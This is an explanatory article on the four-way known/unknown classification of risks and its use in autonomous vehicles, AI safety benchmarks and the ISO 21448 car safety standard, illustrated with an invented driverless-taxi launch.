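# Known and unknown risks: classifying uncertainty by knowledge in autonomous systems

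## What the four categories mean and where they came from

The four-way classification of risks, often called the Rumsfeld matrix, sorts dangers by what people know about them. A known known is a hazard that the people responsible are aware of and understand. A known unknown is a hazard they are aware of but do not understand well enough to predict, or a gap they recognize in their knowledge. An unknown known is a hazard that someone knows about but the people responsible have overlooked, forgotten or never heard of. An unknown unknown is a hazard they neither know about nor suspect. Engineers, regulators and risk analysts apply the scheme to self-driving cars, automated aircraft and other machines that work without constant human control, because these machines meet situations their makers did not list in advance.

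### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as ice on a road. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same ice poses a very different risk on a motorway than on a farm track. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long estimated likelihood and severity together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this practice to AI systems, using only broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is no record of past failures to count.

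*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines uncertainty in the usual way, as imperfect or unknown information about the state of a system or its environment. It also quotes ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The white paper interprets this definition as covering only events that someone has already thought of, but whose occurrence or consequences remain uncertain. Taken strictly, this means that an unknown unknown is not a risk. Many economists follow Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" only for cases with definite numerical probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases without them. *The anatomy of ignorance* adds ignorance as a more extreme state, in which people have not identified some of the possible outcomes.

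Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) reviewed United Nations, European, British and German documents on automated driving in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*. They warn that flawed terminology can complicate dealings between regulators and manufacturers and delay the technology. In car engineering, for example, "safety" means the absence of unreasonable risk, not the absence of all risk. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains that a manufacturer must show that the residual risk, which remains after all measures have been taken, is acceptable by the moral standards of the society where the car will drive.

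### What makes a system autonomous

A system is autonomous to the extent that it senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. A factory robot behind a fence does this too, but its owners control what comes within its reach, and nobody has that control over a street. Developers cannot foresee, when they design a vehicle, every situation it will meet over its lifetime. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) concludes from this that requirements and tests for automated driving are necessarily incomplete and leave a risk that engineers can treat but never eliminate.

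Makers narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the system to work. Madala and Do list examples in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, including snow and rain, traffic signs and road arrows, freeways and straight roads, and pedestrians and skateboarders. Each item has attributes, such as the type and colour of a pedestrian's clothes, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Some items exist only in a few places. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, mentions regional variations in road markings. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), which covers research on hazards that arise without any part breaking, acknowledges that nobody can specify the domain in full.

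Autonomous vehicles rely heavily on machine-learned perception, which adds to the difficulty. Engineers give a program many labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The program picks up correlations in the images, not causes or meanings. If nobody in the images wears a certain type of clothing, the program may miss people wearing it on the road. It may also detect a pedestrian in one camera frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next, and the engineers may be unable to explain why. They therefore have gaps in their knowledge of their own product as well as of the street.

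### Two questions and four cells

The classification sorts hazards into four categories by whether we are aware of them and whether we understand them. Wisakanto and colleagues set out the matrix in this form for AI risks, but an ordinary house can contain hazards of all four kinds.

| | Aware of it | Not aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand it** | Known known: the top stair is loose, and everyone steps over it. | Unknown known: the grandmother knows that the kitchen wiring is too old for a modern oven, but nobody asks her before buying one. |
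| **Do not understand it** | Known unknown: the boiler cuts out on some nights, and no one can tell why or when it will happen next. | Unknown unknown: radon, a radioactive gas, seeps into the cellar of a family that has never heard of it. |

An unknown unknown differs from an event that is merely rare. The applied mathematician Fabio Boschetti illustrates this with a pack of cards. A player who draws at random assumes that the card will be red or black, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the pack also contains thirteen yellow cards on top of the usual fifty-two, the true chances of red and black are two fifths each, which add up to 0.8. The player's mistake was to leave yellow off the list of possible outcomes, and more careful arithmetic about red and black would not have corrected it.

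Boschetti also points out that the answers to both questions are matters of degree, since people can be more or less aware and more or less certain. How much understanding is enough depends on what it is needed for. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, give the example of someone whose watch runs three minutes slow, who knows the time well enough for most purposes but not for getting away from a time bomb. The paper also reserves "known unknown" for gaps in knowledge that a person is aware of when making a decision, since someone may know of a gap but not have it in mind at that moment.

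### Rival ways to draw the axes

Madala and Do instead base the categories on whether something lies within an agent's knowledge and whether the agent has identified it. They write *U* for all knowledge, *K* for the part a given agent possesses and *N* for the rest, so *U* = *K* ∪ *N*. Within *K*, they distinguish *D*, what the agent grasps directly on seeing an object or event, from *I*, what the agent can infer from *D*. Unknown unknowns belong to *N*. Unknown knowns belong mostly to *I*, because the agent had the premises but drew either no conclusion or a wrong one.

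In Madala and Do's classification, the agent can be an engineer, a vehicle or a single machine-learning model, which changes what "unknown known" means. For Wisakanto and colleagues, an unknown known is a risk that the assessors would understand if they noticed it, such as a situation that is familiar in theory but missing from their tests. For Madala and Do, a pedestrian whom a detector finds in one frame and misses in the next can also be an unknown known, because on their account the detector had the knowledge and failed to apply it.

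The two schemes of axes also leave open where a false belief should go, so the same mistake can fall into different categories depending on whose definitions the analyst uses. This seems the more serious problem. Madala and Do describe engineers who know that people of different races will cross the road but wrongly assume that their detector will recognise all of them equally well. They class the resulting failure as an unknown known, which their definitions allow because *I* contains invalid inferences as well as valid ones. Faulkner and colleagues would not count the assumption as knowledge. For them a belief must be approximately true and reasonably well justified, so a false belief is a kind of unknown, and an unknown unknown if its holder does not suspect it. The psychologist Michael Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, likewise treats "false convictions" as one of the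 two main kinds of unknown unknown, the other being matters a person is wholly unaware of.

Other authors focus more on why the knowledge failed to surface. The white paper on certified systems describes unknown knowns as knowledge that people have forgotten or ignored, and Engineering X's *Beyond the boundaries* describes them as knowledge that exists but goes unrecognised. *Public secrets in public health*, a study of a medical research site in Africa, applies the term to inequalities that people there could experience but that often went unacknowledged in public speech and scientific texts. Forgetting, overlooking and keeping quiet are different failures, but in each case the knowledge exists somewhere and does not inform the decision, which is the sense that matters most for engineering.

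Sources also differ on where known unknowns end and unknown unknowns begin. *Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022), an editorial on severe uncertainty, defines known unknowns as uncertainties with measurable probabilities, and unknown unknowns as those of which the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know". But Keynes's own examples were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, which anyone can name as things they do not know. If the test is awareness, these are known unknowns with no calculable probability. The editorial's usage therefore conflates awareness with measurability.

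Software designers may prefer a more practical test. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) defines a known unknown as an event that the designers knew might happen, whose approximate form they knew, and for which they have written software. Its example is a robotic car race that another car joins after the start. An unknown unknown is an event that they did not expect and have no software for. This test is easy to apply, but neither definition covers an event that the designers expected and wrote no software for. Such events are common enough in engineering to deserve a name, and by the awareness test they are not unknown unknowns. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) is much more general and equates the unknown unknown with "ontological uncertainty", complete ignorance in a model of some relevant aspect of the system.

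### History of the phrase

The grid predates its use for risk. In 1955 the American psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised the Johari window, named after their first names. It sorts a person's behaviour, feelings and motives into four panes: open (known to the person and to others), blind (known only to others), hidden (known only to the person) and unknown (known to neither). The grandmother's wiring would go in the blind pane of whoever bought the oven, because the buyer didn't know about it but others did. The later risk matrix has a single "we" in place of self and others.

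The words came from engineering. Faulkner and colleagues report that engineers knew the distinction between known and unknown unknowns in the 1950s. By the late 1960s it was common in American defence procurement. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of new weapons systems into these two kinds, and the industry called unknown unknowns "unk-unks" for short. Krieger (2019), in *Riding Uncertainty*, attributes the shorthand to aerospace firms that had systematically analysed what they thought were all the contingencies and then, in practice, met some they had not imagined.

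The philosopher Ann Kerwin widened the subject from engineering to ignorance in general. Her December 1993 article on medicine, *None too solid*, lists six regions: what we know we do not know, what we do not know we do not know, what we wrongly think we know (error), what we do not know we know (tacit knowing), taboos, and denial. Her "map of ignorance" may be a decade older, since SysCoI's *Taxonomies of the unknown* (2019) dates it to 1983. Writers often credit her with the two-by-two table, but according to Smithson the table is a later summary of her view, and he adapted the version he reproduces. The table's four cells include no separate place for error, which probably accounts for some of the current disagreement over where false beliefs belong.

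Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made three of the four categories famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. Asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction, he replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. (Andreoletti and colleagues place the remark during the invasion of Iraq, which began thirteen months later.) The philosopher Slavoj Žižek added the fourth category, the unknown known, in 2004 to mean the beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about. In a 2013 documentary, Rumsfeld defined the term in two incompatible ways, first as things you think you know but turn out not to, and later as things you know without knowing that you know them.

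### How a hazard changes cells

When a family first learns about radon from a leaflet, the radon level in their cellar changes from an unknown unknown to a known unknown. Measuring it can make it a known known. Madala and Do describe the same path for vehicles. Most unknown unknowns become known unknowns once exposed, but they become known knowns directly if the engineers have enough expertise or can get it from others. An unknown known becomes a known known once someone exposes and analyses it. New unknowns also arise as the surroundings change.

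Forgetting works in the opposite direction. If the people who always stepped over the loose stair rent out the house without mentioning it, the stair becomes an unknown known for the tenants. Reporting a hazard moves it to another category without anyone discovering anything new. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, notes that investigations of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and cost overruns commonly find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the top decision makers. The hazard looked like an unknown unknown to the managers until the inquiry, although that person had known about it all along.

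How a hazard is classified also depends on how finely it is described. Faulkner and colleagues imagine a roulette player who has seen only European wheels, which have a single zero, and who sits down at an American wheel, which also has a 00. The player knows that the next number is unknown but has not imagined that it could be 00, and considers that possibility only on learning which wheel is in use. One of Madala and Do's examples, a pedestrian in a reflective costume, has the same structure. Engineers who record "pedestrian not detected" have listed a known unknown, but they may never have thought of the costume.

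Smithson argues that any statement about ignorance involves three roles: the person who does not know, the person whose unknowns are in question, and the person making the claim. I can say that you do not know that you do not know a particular thing, but I cannot say this about myself in the present, because naming the thing would show that I had thought of it. An engineer can say that there are probably hazards nobody on the team has considered, but cannot give an example. Therefore, only someone else, or the same person later, can label a specific thing an unknown unknown.

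Several people in a company usually hold knowledge about the same risk. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) follows one accepted risk through four roles. An executive accepts it based on a summary, an operator later meets it as an ambiguous system state, a developer has to patch it with partial knowledge of the causes, and an auditor may need to reconstruct whether the risk the executive accepted matched the system as deployed. All four are dealing with the same entry in the risk register, the company's list of recorded risks. An entry that reads only "known unknown" is of little use to the auditor, but one that reads "known unknown to the perception team, March 2026" gives the auditor a team to ask and a date to check against the software running at the time.

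## The case for sorting risks by what is known

The main argument for the four-way classification is practical. Hazards in each category hurt people for a different reason, so a remedy that works well for one may do little for another. A known known does harm when people who understand it don't act on that understanding consistently. A known unknown does harm when people act as if they understood it better than they do. An unknown known does harm because knowledge of it never reaches the people making decisions. If the night shift already knows about a hazard, for example, more road tests are a poor way to learn about it. An unknown unknown does harm because nobody knew about it.

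### Known knowns

Engineers who understand a hazard can write a rule against it, such as never entering a level crossing until there is room on the far side. After every software change, they run regression tests, which replay past situations to check that the change has not broken the rule. Each lesson adds more tests, which makes every release slower and more expensive. Rules can also conflict, so someone has to decide in advance, for example, whether a car may cross a solid white line to get round a broken-down lorry.

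Redundancy deals with equipment that fails while the rule is sound. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, describes the usual arrangements. With two copies of a component, a system can detect that they disagree and switch to a safe state. With three, it can outvote the one that disagrees and keep running. The copies add expense and computing time, and they do not help if all of them fail for the same reason. For example, three copies of one neural network will miss the same pedestrian. Engineers can vary the training images, the type of model, the sensors or the hardware, but a different enough second solution is hard to find because they tend to use machine learning where no other method performs as well.

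### Known unknowns

A safety margin lets people act before they fully understand a hazard. A bridge designer who is unsure of a beam's strength, for example, assumes a heavier load than the bridge is expected to carry. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing the same for AI, by treating the failure rate in a test as a lower bound on the failure rate in use and adding a margin for whatever the test left out. How large to make the margin is a matter of judgement, and a generous one makes the product worse. A taxi that doubles its distance from the car in front will be slow, and other drivers will keep cutting in.

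Experiments can replace the margin with a measurement if the question is narrow. Finding out how far away one camera can detect a pedestrian in fog takes a track, some dummies and a few foggy nights. Delseny and colleagues show that a broad question can require an impractical amount of data. Statistical learning theory gives a limit on how much worse a simple yes-or-no classifier will do in use than it did in training. With high probability, the gap is no larger than a quantity that shrinks roughly as √(*VC*/*N*), where *VC* measures the complexity of the model and *N* is the number of training examples. For a model with a complexity of 10<sup>5</sup>, a gap of about 10<sup>-5</sup> requires some 10<sup>15</sup> examples. The white paper calls this approach correct in theory and intractable in practice, although researchers have proved tighter limits for some cases.

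Developers can also keep the system away from conditions they do not understand by narrowing its operational design domain. In an example from the white paper, a detector misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, it fails about once in seventeen hours. In the countryside, where it meets one an hour, the same detector fails once in a thousand hours, or sixty times less often. However, a taxi company that kept to the countryside could not serve most of its customers, who live in the city.

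### Unknown knowns

Here somebody has to ask people with relevant experience, and doing so in a structured way is called expert elicitation. *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, a 2015 article by Tyson Browning and Ranga Ramasesh in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends long interviews and warns against yes-or-no questions and interviewers who are too fond of the project. It describes a Colorado firm that developed a nonstick surgical probe. Surgeons found it intriguing, but they were not used to operating with a probe, and the product failed. They would have preferred nonstick forceps, and would have said so if the firm had asked. Interviews take up busy people's time. Experts can also be confidently wrong, so important claims still need checking.

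An operator that shares its accident reports can warn other companies that run similar vehicles on similar streets. But it may also give competitors and lawyers material to use against it, so firms have a reason to share late or vaguely.

Under protected reporting, management promises that people who report a problem will not suffer for it. This matters because the person who notices a hazard is often the one who would be blamed for it. Management gives up some of its power to punish mistakes and has to deal with a large number of reports, many of them trivial. The MIT Sloan Management Review article recommends rewarding candour but also warns that too much information can hide a problem as effectively as too little.

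### Unknown unknowns

Nobody can write a rule against a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the available remedies respond to symptoms that many different causes may share. An emergency brake that stops the car for anything solid in its path does not require anyone to have foreseen the object. Layered defences put several such measures in a row. If two layers each miss one dangerous situation in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in ten thousand. If they share a weakness, both can miss as many as one in a hundred, and nobody can rule out a shared weakness when the hazard is unforeseen.

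A general-purpose fallback is a safe action the system can take whatever has gone wrong. For a car this is usually a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop. Delseny and colleagues describe a monitor that checks a neural controller and, when it detects an error, switches control to a simpler program that performs less well but is easier to trust. This works only if the monitor detects the error, and detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving is still a research problem. A false alarm can also stop the car in a live lane, which endangers everyone behind it.

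Staged deployment limits how much harm an unsuspected hazard can do before anyone understands it. Suppose that such a hazard causes an incident once in every 100,000 km, that each taxi drives 200 km a day, and that the company needs two weeks after the first incident to fix the cause. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would cover 2.8 million km in those two weeks and could expect 28 more incidents. A fleet of 20 would cover 56,000 km and, more likely than not, have no more. But the small fleet would take 25 days on average to have its first incident, compared with half a day for the large one, so a company that expands after three weeks without an incident may not have driven far enough to find the hazard.

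Field monitoring is a way to look for signs of trouble without predicting what the trouble will be. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several such measures among its strategies for uncertainty, including alerts for anomalous readings, "canary" indicators that reveal a hazard early, and running an old system alongside its replacement as a fallback. Someone has to read the alerts, and the first useful one may come from a person who has already been frightened or hurt.

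### Hazards that a search would have found

Some supposed unknown unknowns could be found by looking for them. In *A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management* (2014), Ramasesh and Browning separate unknown unknowns that a diligent search would reveal from those that it would not. In a later article, they describe many supposed unknown unknowns as "things no one has bothered to find out". Kim likewise concludes in *Characterizing unknown unknowns* (2012) that many unidentified project risks could have been identified.

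The later article's cases include the 2008 opening of British Airways' Terminal 5 at Heathrow. The project team had tested the building and its services but neglected staff training and logistics. On the first day, many employees arrived late because they could not find parking, and then could not log in to the computers. The airline cancelled hundreds of flights and lost thousands of bags, and the disruption cost it $32 million. Rehearsing an ordinary employee's first morning would probably have exposed both problems.

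Ramasesh and Browning argue that surprises are more likely when a project is complex, hard for its participants to follow, changing quickly or working from vague information. They are also more likely when individuals ignore warnings or the organisation punishes people for raising them. Checking each of these six factors against six areas, such as the people, the tools and the surroundings, gives managers 36 places to look.

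Some of the hazards classed as knowable are unknown knowns, because someone on the project knew the relevant fact all along. Others arise when familiar parts interact in a way nobody had worked out. These are unknown unknowns, but an analyst who studied the connections between the parts might have found them, so general defences should supplement a search for hazards, not replace it.

Readers of Browning's 2019 summary objected that almost anything looks findable after the event. He replied that people often did know the important facts at the time, but his reply does not answer the objection for interactions, which are still judged "findable" with hindsight. The 2014 framework also rests on theory, case analyses and experience. It offers propositions about where surprises arise but does not include a controlled trial of the search tools.

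Deciding when to stop searching is harder. Browning compares it to deciding how much insurance to buy, and suggests stopping when a reasonable effort in all 36 places turns up nothing. One of his readers illustrated the weakness of this rule with the example of a study of police brutality, in which researchers could interview police officers until they heard nothing new without ever speaking to a victim.

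### A driverless taxi in a new city

Suppose a company brings twenty driverless taxis to a port city with trams, river fog and steep cobbled streets. The eight hazards below are invented.

| Category | Hazard | Remedy | Owner | Sign that it should move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Trams cannot swerve and need a long distance to stop. | A rule to give way to trams, with regression tests before each release | Planning software team | A release fails a tram test and nobody can explain why: known unknown |
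| Known known | Salt spray on the harbour road coats the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. | Redundancy: radar and cameras cover the same area | Sensor team | Radar and lidar fail together for no clear reason: known unknown |
| Known unknown | Nobody knows how far away the taxis can detect a pedestrian in river fog. | Trials with dummies, and no service in fog until they are complete | Perception team | Repeated trials give a stable range: known known |
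| Known unknown | Nobody knows how much wet cobbles lengthen braking on the steepest hills. | A safety margin: half the usual speed downhill | Braking team | Brake tests settle the figure: known known |
| Unknown known | Bus drivers know that a school's side gate opens straight onto a bus lane, which taxis may use. | Interviews with bus drivers before launch | City launch manager | A driver mentions the gate: known known |
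| Unknown known | A control-room assistant has seen taxis misread the arrows at roadworks, but she fears blame for reacting slowly. | Protected reporting | Safety office, separate from operations | Her report arrives: known unknown until engineers find the cause |
| Unknown unknown | For one week each winter, a new glass tower throws a stripe of sunlight onto the road, and the cameras take it for a lane marking. | Layered defences: compare cameras with lidar and map, then slow down and stop if they disagree | System safety lead | Stops cluster at one junction: known unknown |
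| Unknown unknown | Gulls learn that the taxis always brake for them and settle on the quay road, where other drivers swerve to avoid them. | Staged deployment, and monitoring of hard braking | Fleet monitoring team | Hard braking increases on the quay: known unknown |

Only the storyteller can fill in the last two rows. The company's own register would contain the remedies, the owners and a budget, but it could not list sunlight, gulls or the school gate. It could list "talk to the bus drivers", which takes little effort and would lead the company to find out about the gate.

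Putting a hazard in the wrong category wastes money or leaves people exposed. If the company treated the school gate as a known unknown, it might pay for a month of camera surveys when a bus driver could have explained the hazard in a minute. If it treated fog as a known known, it might copy the visibility limit from its previous city, even though that city had no river. Interviews could not have revealed the problem with the gulls, because the birds changed their habits only after the taxis arrived.

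When a hazard changes category, the work it requires changes too. Once hard braking starts to cluster on the quay, general monitoring is no longer enough and somebody needs to go and look. The ownership column matters for a similar reason. The safety office is separate from operations because the assistant is afraid of her own manager.

### Recent uses in AI and certification

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest methods for each cell of their matrix for AI risks. They recommend measurement for known knowns and scenario modelling for known unknowns. For unknown unknowns, they recommend exploring possible failure modes, reassessing repeatedly and leaving "ample buffer" in risk estimates. For unknown knowns, they recommend rigorous testing, critical review of assumptions and also monitoring after deployment, because risks that the assessors overlooked often surface in use. The taxi company uses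 monitoring mainly against unknown unknowns. Both choices are reasonable, since nobody can tell beforehand whether the next surprise will be new to everyone or only to the managers. Some remedies therefore serve more than one category, and the classification is more useful for choosing where to start than for assigning each tool to a single cell.

Yu and colleagues applied an adapted version of the matrix to 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful or unreliable behaviour.

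| Category | Benchmarks | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed prompts for documented problems, such as toxic language |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | Searches for new ways to trigger an expected kind of failure |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Problems familiar in other research, such as conditions that differ from the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | Open-ended searches for behaviour that nobody anticipated |

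Yu and colleagues warn that the exact counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements, but the imbalance is far too large for a few disputed labels to explain. It is less clear what the imbalance means. A benchmark compares different models on the same questions, so its makers mostly have to know what they are asking, and the low count in the last row partly reflects what benchmarks are for. Yu and colleagues reply that safety tests should look for unknown risks anyway, because failures that nobody has discovered can still hurt people. A less ambitious finding, that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks include a statement of the risks they leave out, may be easier to act on because adding one takes only a paragraph.

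Company policies show a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers of advanced AI on their commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Nine scored zero and the other three scored at most 10%. Most of the policies focus on a list of familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework did include a workstream for finding new categories of risk, so the idea is not obviously impractical.

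Writing about certification, Delseny and colleagues express the general aim of safety work as an optimisation problem: "maximizing the known knowns while minimizing the unknown unknowns". Because every improvement costs money, they add, engineers in practice look for an acceptable trade-off between safety requirements and cost. The car safety standard ISO 21448 has a similar aim for driving scenarios. This aim is flawed as a formula because nobody can observe the unknown unknowns, and a team could increase the known knowns by listing hundreds of trivial hazards. It is sounder as advice, because finding a new hazard counts as progress. Browning asks his students to compare two very similar projects, one with a hundred risks on its list and one with none. Many executives, he says, wrongly take the empty list as a sign of safety.

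### Severity and the problem of writing things down

The four categories do not distinguish a scratched bumper from a death, as critics can object, and a team that worked through its register by category alone would make bad decisions. The usual solution is to rate severity separately. Wisakanto and colleagues do this alongside their matrix, and so do Yu and colleagues. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. In the taxi example, severity puts the school gate ahead of the salt spray, while the category determines that the remedy is a conversation. Schemes that sort by consequence determine which risk to address first, but not how to address it.

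The answer is weaker for unknown unknowns, because nobody can rate the severity of a hazard nobody has identified. Engineers can still limit that severity. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a crash to a quarter, whatever the cause.

A second objection is that a hazard stops being an unknown unknown once someone writes it down, so the category must always be empty. It does contain no listed hazards, but it is still useful as a budget heading. Browning recommends that projects keep both a reserve for specific risks and a general buffer. The taxi company's spare sensors belong to the first kind of reserve, and its slow expansion and fallback stop belong to the second. If the register had no heading for unlisted hazards, a manager looking for savings could cut the general measures first, because they would not be tied to any entry.

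This leaves the size of the buffer undecided. One of Browning's readers complained that there could be masses of things we do not know about, and asked where the spending should stop. The reader also disliked the term "unknown unknown", because some organisations use it as a "free pass" when thinking gets difficult. The taxi table offers some protection against that abuse. A company that wants to call an accident an unknown unknown should be able to show whom it interviewed, which reports it received and what its monitoring had recorded.

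### Evidence on whether the scheme helps

If a risk's category determines the remedy, people need to agree on the category. The standard check is an inter-rater reliability study, in which two or more people classify the same items separately and compare the results. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives 90% agreement or more as the general goal, says 70% may be enough for an exploratory study, and considers a taxonomy a failure if different people cannot apply it reliably. Experience with AI accidents suggests that this goal is hard to meet. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which covers a public collection of incident reports, found that better definitions and examples can reduce the variation between annotators but not eliminate it.

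Yu and colleagues took sensible precautions. Two of them first coded ten benchmarks independently and discussed every difference. The team then revised its rules, divided up the full set and had a second author check each assignment, settling disagreements by discussion. This procedure produces one agreed label for each benchmark, but it does not measure how often a new pair of coders would reach the same label. A company would want to know that before giving the matrix to its own staff.

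A search of preprints found no study of whether people sort hazards consistently into the four categories, or whether using the categories helps them find more hazards. Psychology or project management journals may contain one. The experiment would not be difficult to run. Several teams could plan the same taxi launch, half of them using the matrix, and the organisers could then score each team's hazards against a list from a real launch. The teams without the matrix would need another checklist of similar length, because an extra hour of thinking about what could go wrong will probably turn up more hazards even without the matrix.

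## Known and unknown scenarios in car safety standards

One of the main car safety standards, ISO 21448, also sorts dangers by what people know, although it does not use the four-way classification. It fills a gap left by an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in a sensor or a program that freezes. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 work out what harm each fault could do, and design the car so that the fault is rare or the car can cope with it. But as the introduction to ISO 21448 explains, ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it does not malfunction (ISO, 2022).

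That assumption is reasonable for airbags and stability control, which ISO 21448 leaves out because engineers already have trusted ways to design and test them. It is not reasonable for a car that has to interpret camera images. Even when the camera works as specified and the software runs without errors, the car can still hit an object that the software misclassified as sky.

ISO 21448 covers this second kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of work on the standard to 2016. ISO published a provisional version in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The full standard extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring cars after release.

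### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or capabilities. The specification may omit an uncommon road sign, leaving the car unable to process it, or the technology may reach a limit, such as the range of a sensor. A triggering condition is a circumstance that causes the insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of a car on a motorway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and its location led to the mistake. Every car of the same model may have the same insufficiency and drive for years without meeting the triggering condition.

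Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car does not respond to a stop sign. The standard separately classifies falling asleep instead of supervising the car as indirect misuse, because the driver can no longer correct the car's errors but does not cause them. Deliberate abuse is out of scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft circulated for comment, mentions drivers who use a substitute hand to defeat the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

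### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, rather than hazards, into four areas according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it makes the car behave hazardously. A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over a short time, including the road, the weather and what everyone involved does. The examples below are set in the invented port city with its driverless taxis.

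| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a tram crosses, and the taxi reliably gives way. | Area 2: a pedestrian steps out in river fog, and the taxi may detect her too late. |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float joins the traffic. Nobody planned for it, but the taxi follows it safely. | Area 3: a new glass tower throws a stripe of sunlight onto the road, and the taxi follows it as a lane marking. |

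According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, what is original in ISO 21448 is that it deals explicitly with area 3.

Like the Rumsfeld matrix, the ISO 21448 table has one axis for awareness, but its other axis is danger instead of understanding. Area 2 can therefore contain both known knowns and known unknowns, since it includes hazards that engineers fully understand and hazards that they don't. Area 4 has no counterpart in the matrix, which sorts only hazards.

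The standard has no separate area for unknown knowns. For the taxi company, the school gate that only the bus drivers know about falls in area 3, along with the glass tower that nobody has thought about. The standard's methods for area 3 are mostly driving and simulation, but the way to find out about the school gate is to interview the bus drivers. The standard does have a place for such knowledge, since the earlier search for triggering conditions draws on experts and field experience, but a company has to remember to include bus drivers among the experts.

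A scenario that the engineers have listed but wrongly believe to be harmless is also hard to place. It belongs in area 2, but they will file it in area 1, and nothing on the diagram will show the mistake. The titles of the test clauses may reflect this problem. The 2021 draft had a clause on "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)", whereas the final clause covers known scenarios in general.

### One scenario through the process

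Suppose a white lorry crosses a junction in the port city shortly after sunrise, with the low sun behind it. The taxi's camera cannot distinguish the lorry's side from the bright sky, so the taxi does not brake. Nobody at the company thought of this scenario before launch, so it starts in area 3.

The company first describes the system and then identifies hazards (clause 6). Its engineers list behaviours of the whole vehicle that could hurt someone, such as failing to brake for an obstacle, whatever the cause. They drop a behaviour only if people can generally control it or if it would cause no harm. The list therefore includes "fails to brake" but not the lorry. Putze and colleagues find this screening too coarse. ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an integrity level by grading severity, controllability and how often people are exposed. At this stage ISO 21448 reduces severity and controllability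 to yes or no, leaves out exposure and gives no general reason why that is enough.

The engineers next search systematically for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). They think of fog, rain and dazzling headlights, but not of the sun behind a white lorry. To continue, they have to show that the remaining risk is below the limit they have set and that no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The second condition is useful because a low average risk could hide a high risk to some groups, such as people in wheelchairs.

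The company then plans its tests (clause 9). It checks the known scenarios (clause 10) by testing the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and finally the whole car. It also has to evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios (clause 11), for example by driving for a long time on ordinary roads. During one such drive, the safety driver has to brake for a white lorry that the taxi has ignored, which moves the scenario into area 2. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a pedestrian emergency braking system, also reclassifies any unknown hazardous scenario found in validation as known. The developers then estimate how likely the car is to meet other unknown ones.

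The engineers then go back to clause 8 and change the car. They could fit a camera that works better in glare, or let the radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. They could also forbid eastbound trips on the harbour road in the hour after sunrise. This restriction is quick but leaves the insufficiency in place. If a police officer diverts a taxi onto the harbour road during that hour, it will still face the low sun. For this reason, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out of its operational design domain at short notice.

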